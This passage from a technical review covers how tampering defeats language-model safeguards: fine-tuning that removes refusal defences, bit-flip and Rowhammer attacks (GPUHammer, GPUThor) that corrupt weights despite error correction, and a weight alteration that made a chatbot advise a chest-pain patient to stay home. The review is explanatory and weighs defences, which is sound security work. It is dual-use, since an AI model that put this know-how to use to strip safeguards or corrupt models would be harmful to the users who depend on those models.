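TAR again resisted tampering better than most defences, but it again reduced the model's general ability. The published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its general-knowledge score had dropped from about 45% to 18% before any tampering.

These results support the finding that current safeguards rarely survive directed weight changes. They can't confirm that tampering predicts the success of prompts, because Hossain and colleagues tested no prompt attacks. Such predictions may be difficult because models respond so similarly to tampering. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the average score under harmful tampering ranged only from 0.82 to 0.85, which may be too narrow a range to distinguish models that resist prompts well from those that don't.

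The result of a tampering test, like that of a prompt test, depends on how hard the tester tries. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a deliberately weakened fine-tuning attack. On Qwen3-8B, one of them lowered the harmfulness score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, no defended model in this comparison scored below 0.82. A developer who had run only the weaker test would have thought the model well protected. Casper and colleagues list how to choose modifications for worst-case estimates as an open problem. They note that most research has focused on fine-tuning, and that few studies have tested defences against pruning, quantization or model merging.

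## Where quantized models are most fragile

A bit flip changes one stored number, and in a quantized model the damage depends heavily on the format of that number. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues tested five image classifiers, one speech classifier and four language models. All ten stored nearly all their parameters in 8 bits and a few in a wider format. Random flips in those few did far more harm than random flips in the 8-bit weights.

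### Why some parameters stay in a wide format

An 8-bit layer multiplies integers and adds up the products. If weights and inputs both run from −127 to 127, one product can be as large as 16,129, and the sum of three such products exceeds the largest signed 16-bit integer, 32,767. The hardware therefore keeps the running total in 32 bits. It also adds each unit's bias to this total, so the common software frameworks store biases as 32-bit integers on the same scale and add them without conversion.

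Precision also matters more for a bias than for a weight. The rounding errors of many weights tend to cancel, but a bias is added to every output of its unit, so an error in it shifts them all in the same direction. Storing biases at higher precision takes little extra memory. A convolution with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3-by-3 filters has about 2.4 million weights and 512 biases, so even with four times as many bits per bias as per weight, the biases take up less than 0.1% of the layer's memory.

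Normalization weights, which rescale the values passed between layers, are a similar exception in language models. The official Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 files in the GGUF format store these weights in floating point.

### One flip in 8 bits and one flip in 32

The running total counts in steps of s_w × s_x, where s_w is the scale of the weights and s_x the scale of the inputs. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes it by 128 steps of s_w. The largest possible input is 127 steps of s_x, so a single flip in a weight can change the total by at most

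128 × 127 = 16,256 steps.

A bias has the same scale as the total, so flipping its bit k, counted from 0 at the right, changes the total by 2^k steps. For bit 14, that is 16,384 steps, so flipping any of the top 18 bits of a 32-bit bias changes the total more than the worst possible flip in a weight. This holds whatever the two scales are.

The table uses the weight scale of 0.01 from the earlier example and an input scale of 0.05, so one step of the total is 0.0005.

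| Flip | Change in the total |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of a weight, input of 1 | 0.01 |
| Top bit of a weight, input of 1 | 1.28 |
| Top bit of a weight, largest input (6.35) | 8.13 |
| Bit 14 of the bias | 8.19 |
| Bit 20 of the bias | 524 |
| Top bit of the bias | 1.07 million |

A flipped weight also has no effect when its input is zero, which is common after ReLU. The bias is added whatever the input is, and a convolution adds it at every position in the image.

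A change of a million doesn't reach the next layer at full size, because that layer receives an 8-bit number. If that number can represent values up to 6.35, anything larger becomes 6.35. A flip in one of the higher bits of a bias therefore leaves the unit stuck at the top or bottom of its range, regardless of the image. A unit stuck at the bottom has much the same effect as a missing unit, while one stuck at the top sends a strong false signal to all the layers that follow.

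Flipping a bit in a floating-point parameter is dangerous mainly when it is an exponent bit, as in the earlier 16-bit example. In a 32-bit parameter, 23 of the bits are mantissa bits, which hold the number's digits, and flipping any one of them changes 0.85 to a value between 0.60 and 0.98. Most bits in a normalization weight are therefore fairly harmless, which Abumandour and colleagues give as the reason their language models took more flips to fail than their classifiers.

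### Random flips in ten models

The first test flipped one random bit at a time. In ResNet18, which classified 95.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, a flip in a high-precision parameter lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with 0 for a flip in a quantized weight. A flip in a high-precision parameter also typically changed 54% of the values passed between layers by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in a quantized weight. The language models showed the same contrast in perplexity.

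A median of 0 means only that at least half of the flips in quantized weights did no measurable harm. Some did a lot.

Abumandour and colleagues then let flips accumulate. When they spread up to 64 flips over all the parameters, the median accuracy of most models hardly changed, and the four language models fell to chance accuracy in at most 12.5% of runs. When the flips landed only in high-precision parameters, the six classifiers fell to chance in at least 89.8% of runs within 32 flips, and the language models did so in at least 81.5% of runs within 64 flips. Among the runs that reached chance, the median number of flips needed was 24 or fewer for every model.

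These flips were random except for the kind of parameter they hit, and choosing them required no gradients or parameter values. Fawzi and colleagues had found something similar for inputs, where a little freedom of choice removed most of the protection that randomness gives. Rakin and colleagues had to search through the weights to choose their thirteen flips, and defenders could hope to make that search harder, but that defense would not help here because these flips need no search.

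If anything, the percentages understate the damage, because a run counted as a failure only when accuracy fell to the level of always giving the most common answer, which was 11.2% for the CIFAR-10 test images. A classifier that dropped from 96% to 15% would not have counted as a failure.

Storing the weights in fewer bits didn't protect the models, because it leaves the biases and normalization weights in high precision. Two ResNets with 6-bit or 4-bit weights fell to chance accuracy in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 96% of runs in both a 6-bit and a 4-bit format. Halving the number of bits per weight roughly doubles the share of the model's bits that belong to high-precision parameters.

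The researchers trained the six classifiers for another 50 rounds while flipping up to four high-precision bits per round. This repaired some of the damage in the two larger ResNets, but ResNet18 still ended at a mean accuracy of 16.4% and ResNet50 at 24.6%. The other four classifiers fell to chance accuracy in every run.

### How an average over all bits hides the weak part

The 8-bit weights hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits in the six classifiers, and over 99.96% in the four language models. Suppose that 0.2% of a classifier's bits are in high-precision parameters, that each flip there costs 75 points, and that all other flips cost nothing. The average cost of a random flip is then

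0.002 × 75 = 0.15 points,

which looks like excellent robustness. A tester who tried 100 single flips would miss the high-precision parameters entirely with a probability of 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%. Ten flips in each kind of parameter would have revealed the problem at once.

A 2019 study by Hong, Frigo and colleagues helps explain quantization's reputation for robustness. They found that bit flips at unknown locations could ruin a 32-bit VGG-16, but found no parameters that vulnerable once the network was quantized to 8 bits. Quantization deserves this reputation when faults are spread evenly over a large model.

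The same number of bit flips, spread over all parameters, is more likely to ruin a small quantized model than a large one. The speech classifier has only 22,600 parameters, and 32-bit values make up 9.7% of its bits. Such flips reduced it to guessing in 33.4% of runs. But this comparison uses a fixed number of flips, not a fixed error rate. Sixty-four flips are about one bit in 3,000 for the speech classifier and about one in 500 million for the largest language model. If every bit is equally likely to fail, the risk depends on the absolute number of high-precision bits, and larger models have more of them.

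High-precision parameters can't explain all the failures when bit flips are spread evenly. In the language models, these parameters hold less than 0.04% of the bits, so 64 random flips have at most a 2.5% chance of hitting any of them. But one of these models dropped to chance accuracy in up to 12.5% of runs, so most of those failures must have started in the 8-bit weight tensors. The scales are a likely source, because the Q8_0 format used here stores a floating-point scale with each small block of weights.

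*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) analyses this weakness for layers in which all the weights share one scale S and one zero point Z, an offset that shifts the range. A stored integer q then stands for the weight

w = S × (q − Z).

A flip in q changes one weight. A flip in Z shifts every weight in the layer by the same amount, and a flip in S multiplies them all. With n weights of B_w bits each, the chance that a random flip hits S or Z is

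(B_S + B_Z) / (n × B_w + B_S + B_Z),

where B_S and B_Z are the widths of the scale and the zero point. For a million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero point, this is 1 in 200,000. Random testing would almost never find a fault that can ruin the whole layer.

The number of weights changed by one bit flip depends on the format. In *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026), one selected flip in a matrix of Llama-3-8B changed a single weight when the matrix was unquantized and 70 weights under AWQ. In Seed-Q, a format that regenerates weights from a stored seed, it changed 16.77 million, nearly all of the matrix. These counts don't measure harm directly, since one weight made huge can do more damage than many slightly altered ones.

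### Chosen flips in the weights of language models

The 8-bit weights are vulnerable to an attacker who can choose which ones to change. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) flipped 50 chosen bits in INT8 versions of five language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and 100 in FP4 (4-bit floating-point) versions. They aimed to make the answers wrong but still readable. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

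| Model | INT8 before | INT8 after | FP4 before | FP4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 72.3 | 12.3 | 58.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.7 | 7.6 | 63.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 8.7 | 74.4 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7 | 9.1 | 93.3 | 9.8 |

Larger models were not more robust. One damaged model produced an ordinary sentence identifying Mauna Kea as the world's tallest mountain, which a user could take for a common mistake.

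The evidence that the text stayed natural is weaker than the evidence that it became wrong. A language model rated naturalness from 0 to 100 and gave the attacked INT8 models scores between 60 and 67 on GSM8K questions. However, its instructions were to be generous and to give 60 to 80 even to awkward or meaningless sentences. Perplexity also rose, from 19.5 to 60.4 for the INT8 version of Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier attack that produced gibberish had a perplexity of 550,000, but an operator who monitored perplexity could probably notice the smaller rise too.

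*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) provides the comparison with random changes that Xu and colleagues' main results lack. It uses floating-point formats, in which flipping the sign bit turns a weight w into −w. Two chosen sign flips lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on 50 mathematics problems from 78% to 0%, while 27 random sign flips lowered it to 70%. After 100 random sign flips each, Qwen3-4B went from 86% to 80% and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 94% to 92%.

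The result for Qwen3-30B-A3B is surprising because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, or experts. The two flips were in different experts, so most tokens should have avoided the damage. Galil and colleagues suggest that a damaged expert corrupts the model's representation of some tokens and that attention, which lets later tokens draw on earlier ones, spreads the corruption. In another example, with one exponent flip, the output was gibberish from the first word, although the damaged expert handled only 4.14% of the tokens. That expert had been active while the model read the question.

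Random flips did much more damage in the exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a single randomly picked weight brought the same model down to 6%. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers removes this danger for those weights, but any scale or normalization weight kept in floating point is still vulnerable. *SBFA* (2025) also found that one chosen flip was typically enough to do maximal damage to both small and large language models in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. Models of about the same size differed considerably in how many bits could do this much damage.

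Galil and colleagues leave the effect of exponent flips on quantized models to future work. They report results for sign flips in 8-bit image classifiers, including a ResNet-50 that lost 99.4% of its accuracy after one flip, but they give the same figures for full-precision versions of the same networks. One set is probably mislabeled, so the figures are poor evidence about 8-bit weights.

### Single flips carried over to other models

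Developers often build a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, by adding an image component to an existing language model and training the combination further. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, asked whether a single-bit flip that damages a language model also damages the vision-language models built from it. They took 64 candidate flips from each of five published attack methods, tested each flip alone on the language model, then repeated it at the same place in three vision-language models built from that model. They stored the affected matrix as INT8 for the flip and ran the model in BF16.

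The strictest measure counts the flips that removed at least half of a model's accuracy. Only 2 of the 320 flips did so in Llama-2-7B, compared with 79 in each of its descendants, mostly because the tests differed. The language models answered questions with four options, on which Llama-2-7B scored 47.1%. Even if a flip reduced it to guessing, at 25%, it would lose only 47% of its accuracy. The questions about images were open-ended, so accuracy could fall to zero. To avoid this problem, the table counts the flips that removed at least 10% of a model's accuracy.

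| Original language model | Harmful flips in the original (of 320) | Harmful flips in its descendants (of 320) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85 | 79 to 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 5 to 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 123 | 115 to 132 |

The flips did about as much harm in the descendants as in the originals, even though further training had changed the weights. The harm varied much more between model families. Gemma-2-2B was hardly affected, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it has fewer extreme activations to amplify an error. But random flips in high-precision parameters reduced models including Gemma-2-2B to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs. A model whose 8-bit weights tolerate flips can therefore still be fragile elsewhere.

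Accuracy scores also didn't reveal some of the changes. At least 14 flips in Llama-2-7B made it give the same answer to more than half of the questions but reduced its accuracy by less than 10%.

*Rotated Robustness* includes a random baseline for INT8 weights, which both of these studies lack. Without a defence, its eight language models reached a perplexity above 100 after 2 to 18 chosen bit flips. In four of the models, Liu and Chen also flipped about three in every ten thousand bits at random, or 15.7 million bits in Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares these results with the others.

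| Source | Parameters flipped | Chosen flips | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | INT8 or FP4 weights | 50 or 100 flips: mathematics accuracy of 0% to 12% | none in the comparison |
| Galil and colleagues | Floating-point weights, sign bits | 2 flips: 78% to 0% | 27 flips: 78% to 70% |
| Wang and colleagues | INT8 weights | 1 flip: 2% to 38% of candidates cost the original at least a tenth of its accuracy | none |
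| *Rotated Robustness* | INT8 weights | 2 to 18 flips: perplexity above 100 | 0.9 to 15.7 million flips: perplexity above 100 in 0.1% to 3.4% of trials |

The gap in damage between chosen and random bit flips in 8-bit weights is even wider in language models than in the image classifiers of 2019. A single chosen flip raised the perplexity of the INT8 version of Llama-2-7B from 5.18 to about 21,800. In high-precision parameters, a flip does not have to be carefully chosen to do serious damage.

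### Limiting activations and adding exits

Range restriction is an early defence against faults of this size. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes a version that records the largest value each layer produces on training data and later caps anything above it at that value. This reduces a huge error to a moderate one, which the network can often tolerate. In one example, a fault changed a car's steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and the restriction brought it back to 156.91°. Across several classifiers, the share of faults that changed the answer fell from 14.92% to 0.44%, while computation increased by about 0.5%.

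Chen and colleagues designed that defence for a different fault. They assumed that memory was already protected and that at most one error occurred per run, in the middle of a calculation. But a flipped bias stays in memory and affects the calculation for every input.

When Abumandour and colleagues added range restriction to their six classifiers, the flips succeeded just as often. An 8-bit network already cuts off values at the ends of its integer range, and in 91% of the layers the new limits were identical to the old ones. In the earlier example, a limit of 6.35 does not correct a unit stuck at 6.35, even if its normal output is 0.5. Stricter limits, set separately for each channel and applied to every operation, reduced the share of runs in which ResNet50 fell to chance accuracy from 89.8% to 66.5%. The other five models still failed in at least 96.8% of runs.

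*Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds small classifiers to the inner layers of a network and randomly picks which one answers each input. A fault near the end of the network then can't affect an answer from an earlier classifier. The defence leaves the original weights unchanged, but it requires training and storing the extra classifiers. It mainly targets attacks that change the answer for particular images, and it reduced their success rate by a factor of five to ten.

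With Aegis, a gradient-based search for damaging weights in ResNet18 also needed up to 38.4 times as many flips to reduce the network to guessing. Against random flips in high-precision parameters, Aegis raised the median number needed only from 4 to 6, and every attack run still succeeded. Most of the fragile biases come so early in the network that at least eight of the nine exits depend on them. Training the extra classifiers on these same flips raised the median to 10, but 99% of attack runs still succeeded.

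### Rotating the weights of language models

*Rotated Robustness* addresses the extreme activations that Wang and colleagues suspect of causing this fragility. Some channels in a language model carry values far larger than the rest. In OPT-125M, one channel reaches about 6 while its neighbours mostly stay within 0.2 of zero. Each activation multiplies any error in the weight applied to it, so the same bit flip causes an error about thirty times as large in that channel.

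The defence spreads that large value over many channels. Write a layer as Y = XW, with activations X and weights W, and take a matrix Q whose transpose Qᵀ undoes it. Then

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW),

so the program can store the rotated weights QᵀW, rotate the activations as they arrive, and get the same result apart from rounding. With two channels, a suitable rotation turns (6, 0) into (4.24, 4.24). Spread evenly over all 768 channels of the layer, a value of 6 becomes 6/√768, or about 0.22, in each. A weight error of 1.28 would then shift the output by 0.28 instead of 7.68. This calculation covers the contribution of one channel. The contributions of several channels can still add up.

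Under random flips, 34 of 1,000 trials on the undefended Qwen2.5-7B ended with a perplexity above 100. With the rotation, none did, and the highest perplexity was 8.43. The improvement is less certain for the other three models, which failed in only one or two trials without the rotation, but their worst perplexities also fell sharply.

Chosen flips became much less effective too. Liu and Chen repeated the search on the rotated weights, allowing up to 100 flips. Six of the eight models stayed below a perplexity of 100 throughout. OPT-125M crossed that threshold after 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B after 99.

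Much of this benefit comes from rotation in general. A generic rotation, designed to make quantization more accurate, did about as well on the five largest models. It did clearly worse on the three smallest, where perplexity passed 100 after 40 to 80 flips. The advantage on small models depends partly on a setting that the researchers chose separately for them. With the setting used for large models, SmolLM2-360M would have passed 100 somewhere between 30 and 50 flips, about where it did under the generic rotation.

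The rotation adds modest overhead and requires no retraining. On an Nvidia H200 processor, it increased storage by 0.1% to 0.6%, the time to read a prompt by 5.2% to 14.1%, and the time to produce each token by 0.5% to 9.8%.

The defence's main weakness is that it protects only the INT8 weights of the linear layers, and the tests assumed that no flips occurred anywhere else. Embeddings, scales and normalization weights stay exposed. Rotation can't simply be extended to normalization weights, because rescaling each channel and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. The defence therefore doesn't protect the high-precision parameters where errors did most of the damage in Abumandour and colleagues' language models. It also adds data to memory, including a 32-bit index for every input channel, and Liu and Chen do not claim that the defence can survive errors in that data.

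### Protecting the few parameters that matter most

Much of the literature has the same gap. Zhang and colleagues, whose verification program checks biases as well as weights, noted in 2025 that most existing bit-flip attacks targeted only weights. Defences also focused on weights. Abumandour and colleagues describe one that assumes biases are too small to hit precisely, and an error-correcting scheme that leaves 32-bit biases unprotected. Another defence, storing each weight in a single bit, raised the average number of chosen flips needed to defeat ResNet-20 from 28 to 541, but it doesn't change the high-precision parameters because reducing them to one bit lowers accuracy too much.

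Selective protection can work well when it covers the right parameters. Galil and colleagues tested an attacker who could make up to ten chosen bit flips. ResNet-18 lost 88.9% of its accuracy without protection and none with 1% of its parameters protected. They write that this level of protection stopped the attack on every model they tried, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.3%. In a separate test with 100,000 random sign flips, protecting a random 20% of the sign bits barely helped. *SANAI* similarly found that the top 1% of weights accounted for the damage in an 8-bit ResNet-18. Protecting the layers that held those weights, about a quarter of the model, kept accuracy at 95.0% with 6% of the bits flipped. Extending the protection to the next 8% of weights did not help further.

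High-precision parameters are easier to protect than sensitive weights in one respect, because a developer doesn't have to search for them. Galil and colleagues mention keeping several copies of a bit and taking a majority vote. Keeping two extra copies of every high-precision parameter would add about 0.4% to the storage of a classifier in which they make up 0.2% of the bits, less than 0.1% to that of the four language models, and about 19% to that of the small speech classifier. The copies would have to be far enough apart in memory that one fault couldn't corrupt two of them, and the program would have to compare them often enough to catch an error before it affected many answers. Error-correcting memory also relies on redundancy, but it covers everything in memory, including scales and biases, and needs less extra storage than full copies.

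## Faults produced in real hardware

Most of the bit-flip results so far come from programs that change stored numbers and run the network again. These simulations usually flip bits independently at random or let the tester choose any bit. Real faults can cluster, affect certain values more than others and recur in the same places. Whether they reach a model depends on the memory chip, its error correction and who can run programs on the machine.

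### Electromagnetic faults in four classifiers

*The Weight of a Bit* reports how much accuracy four image classifiers lost when an electromagnetic pulse disturbed a real memory chip holding some of their weights. The researchers stored ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11 in 32-bit and 16-bit floating point (FP32 and FP16) and as 8-bit and 4-bit integers (INT8 and INT4). The chip held only 4 MB, so they tested one 4 MB segment of weights at a time, then put the damaged data back into the network, which ran on an ordinary computer rather than on the disturbed hardware. This gave 352 damaged networks, each tested on 4,096 ImageNet photographs.

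In floating point, all three ResNets fell almost to the 0.1% accuracy of random guessing, whichever segment the pulse damaged. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of VGG-11 in all four formats and of the integer ResNets that kept some accuracy. The researchers left out ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 in INT4 because their accuracy was too low everywhere to compare.

| Network and format | Segments | Before | Fault near the start | Fault in the middle | Fault near the end |
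|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, FP32 | 127 | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 64 | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 62.84 |
| VGG-11, INT8 | 32 | 68.2 | 0.15 | 68.14 | 54.13 |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 16 | 68.2 | 0.07 | 65.03 | 20.21 |
| ResNet-18, INT8 | 3 | 68.8 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 6.37 |
| ResNet-34, INT8 | 6 | 72.6 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 53.05 |
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 7 | 75.2 | 0.15 | 5.20 | 49.10 |
| ResNet-50, INT4 | 4 | 74.7 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 22.19 |

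A fault near the start destroyed the accuracy of every network in every format, so INT8 gave no protection there, which is also where AlexNet had been most fragile. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of around 70% for INT8 VGG-11 under faults, which applies only to faults in the middle.

The integer versions did better even though each pulse reached a larger share of the network. A 4 MB segment holds about one million weights in FP32, four million in INT8 and eight million in INT4. One pulse therefore hit less than 1% of VGG-11 in FP32 and about 6% in INT4. The ResNet results are hard to compare with the others because a single segment covers about a third of ResNet-18 in INT8.

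### Why floating-point and integer weights fail differently

Many of the damaged bytes became eight ones, or seven ones and a zero. In FP32, a weight made of four such bytes has its exponent at or near the maximum. The weight becomes NaN ("not a number"), the code for an invalid result, if all 32 bits are 1, and about −1.7 × 10³⁸ if each byte is seven ones and a zero. The weights in one segment of ResNet-18 lay between −1.04 and 0.76 before the pulse and reached magnitudes of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ after it.

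A NaN weight multiplied by any input, even zero, gives NaN, and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. A single damaged weight can therefore make its unit's output NaN for every image, and the next layer can spread the NaN to all its units. Redundancy doesn't help, because correct terms can't cancel a NaN. FP16 is no safer, since both byte patterns produce NaN there. The one exception in the table is the last segment of VGG-11, perhaps because a weight in the final layer affects the score of only one class.

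In INT8, eight ones represent −1. With a scale of 0.01 and no offset, setting all eight bits to one changes a weight of 0.85 to −0.01, which is almost the same as removing the connection. The middle segments of VGG-11 fall mostly in its first dense layer, which holds about three quarters of its weights. Cheney and colleagues had found the matching layer of AlexNet extremely tolerant of removed connections, so it isn't surprising that INT8 VGG-11 kept its accuracy there.

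The researchers attribute the robustness of integers to their limited range, since no fault can push an INT8 value outside −128 to 127. That reason is sound in general, but the integers also benefited from this chip's particular faults, which set many bytes to all ones, or −1 in INT8. If the pulse had set those bytes to 127 instead, each damaged weight would have taken the largest value in its group. Some damaged bytes took other values, so the −1 pattern can explain only part of the result. The pattern may also help explain why INT4 did worse. All ones still stand for −1, but the largest INT4 value is 7, so a damaged weight has a seventh of the maximum magnitude, compared with less than 1% in INT8.

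Simulations with independent bit flips would have missed this pattern and its regularity. Damage was dense in the first 2 MB of the chip and sparse in the rest, and the same places failed again after restarts and on later days. The 352 results therefore show what one fault pattern does to many different sets of weights. Another chip could give different figures, though the gap between floating-point and integer weights is large enough that it would probably remain.

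*The Weight of a Bit* also describes earlier experiments on small devices. In one, electromagnetic pulses during the loading of INT8 weights reduced the accuracy of lightweight models by up to 40%, but affected larger models less. In another, a pulse made a microcontroller skip an instruction, which changed the network's answer. The weights stayed the same, so tests that perturb weights would not cover this kind of fault.

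### More bit flips than error correction can repair

Attackers can also cause faults with software alone. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first such attack on a separate graphics card, which flipped eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 and reduced the accuracy of neural networks by up to 80%. According to iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack*, 16-bit floating-point weights were especially vulnerable because of their exponents. Error correction stopped the attack, according to a July 2025 Nvidia notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

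In August 2026, the same University of Toronto group published a stronger attack that got past error correction (Lin, Qu and colleagues, *GPUThor*). With error correction off, the attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack.

These cards store 8 check bits for every 16 bytes of data. The code can repair one wrong bit in such a group and detect two. A miniature code with the same abilities stores one bit as four copies, so that only 0000 and 1111 are valid:

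- One flip turns 0000 into 0001. The nearest valid value is 0000, so the hardware restores it.
- Two flips give 0011, which is equally close to both valid values. The hardware can report an error but can't repair it.
- Three flips give 0111, which is closest to 1111. The hardware "repairs" it to 1111, so all four bits are now wrong.

Lin and colleagues saw the third case on a real card. Three bits flipped, error correction flipped a fourth, and the card recorded the error as corrected.

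Error correction worked against the earlier attacks because their flips almost never fell in the same group. If F flips land independently among the G groups in a gigabyte, the expected number of groups with two flips is about

F² / (2G),

where G is about 67 million.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Expected groups with two flips |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | 16 | 0.000002 |
| Strongest attack before GPUThor | 758 | 0.004 |
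| GPUThor on an A6000 | 114,488 | 98 |
| GPUThor on an A5000 | 377,552 | 1,062 |

The number of uncorrectable errors grows with the square of the number of flips. Lin and colleagues searched about half a gigabyte of the A6000 and found 53 double flips, where the formula predicts 49. In a quarter of a gigabyte of the A5000, they found 306, where it predicts 266. The usual assumption in simulations, that flips are independent, therefore describes fairly well how these faults spread over small groups, but it describes the electromagnetic faults badly.

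The A6000 was the only card the researchers owned, and the only one on which they could test the attack with error correction turned on. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that left error correction off and didn't let customers turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack defeated error correction on all four cards, which is a broader claim than the tests support.

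On the A6000, attacking four memory banks for about a day each caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it miscorrected silently. A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. At about one error an hour and 18 minutes per restart, the card would be out of service for about 23% of the time. (The figure of one error every two hours in early news reports came from a single memory bank.)

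Detecting an error also didn't fully contain the damage. The card kept running for about ten milliseconds afterward, long enough for the researchers to take control of the host computer. This worked only when the IOMMU, a hardware feature that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was off. With the silent error, they took control even with the IOMMU on.

A silent error is the most worrying kind for a stored model, because a wrong weight could stay in use unnoticed. But only one of the 95 errors that the card failed to repair was silent. With error correction on, the attack usually caused a crash rather than subtly wrong answers.

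### Affected cards and Nvidia's advice

Lin and colleagues found bit flips in the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all from Nvidia's Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory. They found none in an A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090 or mobile RTX 3080, or in workstation cards from the newer Ada generation. They searched only one gigabyte on each of these cards, and note that a more sophisticated attack might still work. Some of these cards also use GDDR6, so the memory type alone doesn't determine whether a card is vulnerable.

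The A100, a server card, is on neither list. Lin and colleagues point out that its error correction has the same limits and so could also miss three flips in one group, but they didn't show that anyone can cause such flips in an A100.

The attacker must be able to run a program on the card but doesn't need administrator rights. The attacker could be another customer sharing the card, or untrusted code on a single-user machine. The takeover with error correction on tested the second situation. Someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot doesn't have this access. Two other teams had taken over host computers through Ampere cards earlier in 2026, but Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the IOMMU had to be disabled, as it is by default in the BIOS.

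Lin and colleagues told Nvidia about GPUThor in April, and Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarized the advice for its members. Nvidia recommends using error correction and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing how customers share cards, and choosing data-centre products where security matters most. It says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The takeover through the silent error is a reason to prefer "substantially limit" to "block". A driver update alone can't fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory.

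### Telling attacks from ordinary memory errors

Errors this severe are rare in ordinary operation. In the supercomputer logs that Cui and colleagues examined, the rate was about one double-bit error per graphics processor every 62 years. The A6000 under attack had about one an hour, roughly half a million times that rate. The cards and conditions differed, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap.

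A sudden run of uncorrectable errors is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't prove an attack, because a single defective processor can also cause a long run of errors, as one did on that supercomputer. Either way, the operator should take the card out of service. Nvidia's cards also replace a damaged row with a spare after each uncorrectable error, and report themselves as defective when a bank runs out of spares. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours.

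Counting corrected errors could give an earlier warning, since single flips are much more common than double ones, but Lin and colleagues found that the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The silent error also did not trigger a row replacement, so an operator who watched only for replacements would have missed it.

Number format can also affect both how often ordinary faults occur and how often they change the network's answer. *The Weight of a Bit* describes a radiation test on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. A version with 1-bit weights was about 39% less sensitive to faults than the full-precision version, probably because it had fewer bits to hit. But the share of its faults that changed the answer was about 12% higher. A simulation that flips the same number of bits in both versions would miss the first effect and could rank the two versions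 in the wrong order.

### Changing weights after a model has loaded

Research by the security company Eclypsium, published on 29 October 2026, concerned a different route to the weights. Lyngaas (2026) reported it for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes it as a demonstration done with Nvidia.

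According to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In their other example, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical care at once. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing.

The attack requires control of a sufficiently privileged part of the machine and doesn't depend on disturbing memory cells. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists software, firmware and memory controllers among the possible parts. Software with that much control can write any value to any weight, so limits on the number of flipped bits mean little, and storing weights as integers gives no protection. Fine-tuning and other tampering attacks also choose new weights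 freely, so they model this threat more closely than bit-flip tests do.

The demonstration used Nvidia's platform, but Eclypsium said that the problem also affects other hardware. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, and Eclypsium briefed the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protection blocks them effectively. Eclypsium's findings and Nvidia's reply can both be true, because the attack starts from a machine on which such protection has failed or is missing. The two examples show that the attack is possible, but not how reliably it changes answers to other questions or how often attackers gain the access it needs.

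### What each protection covers

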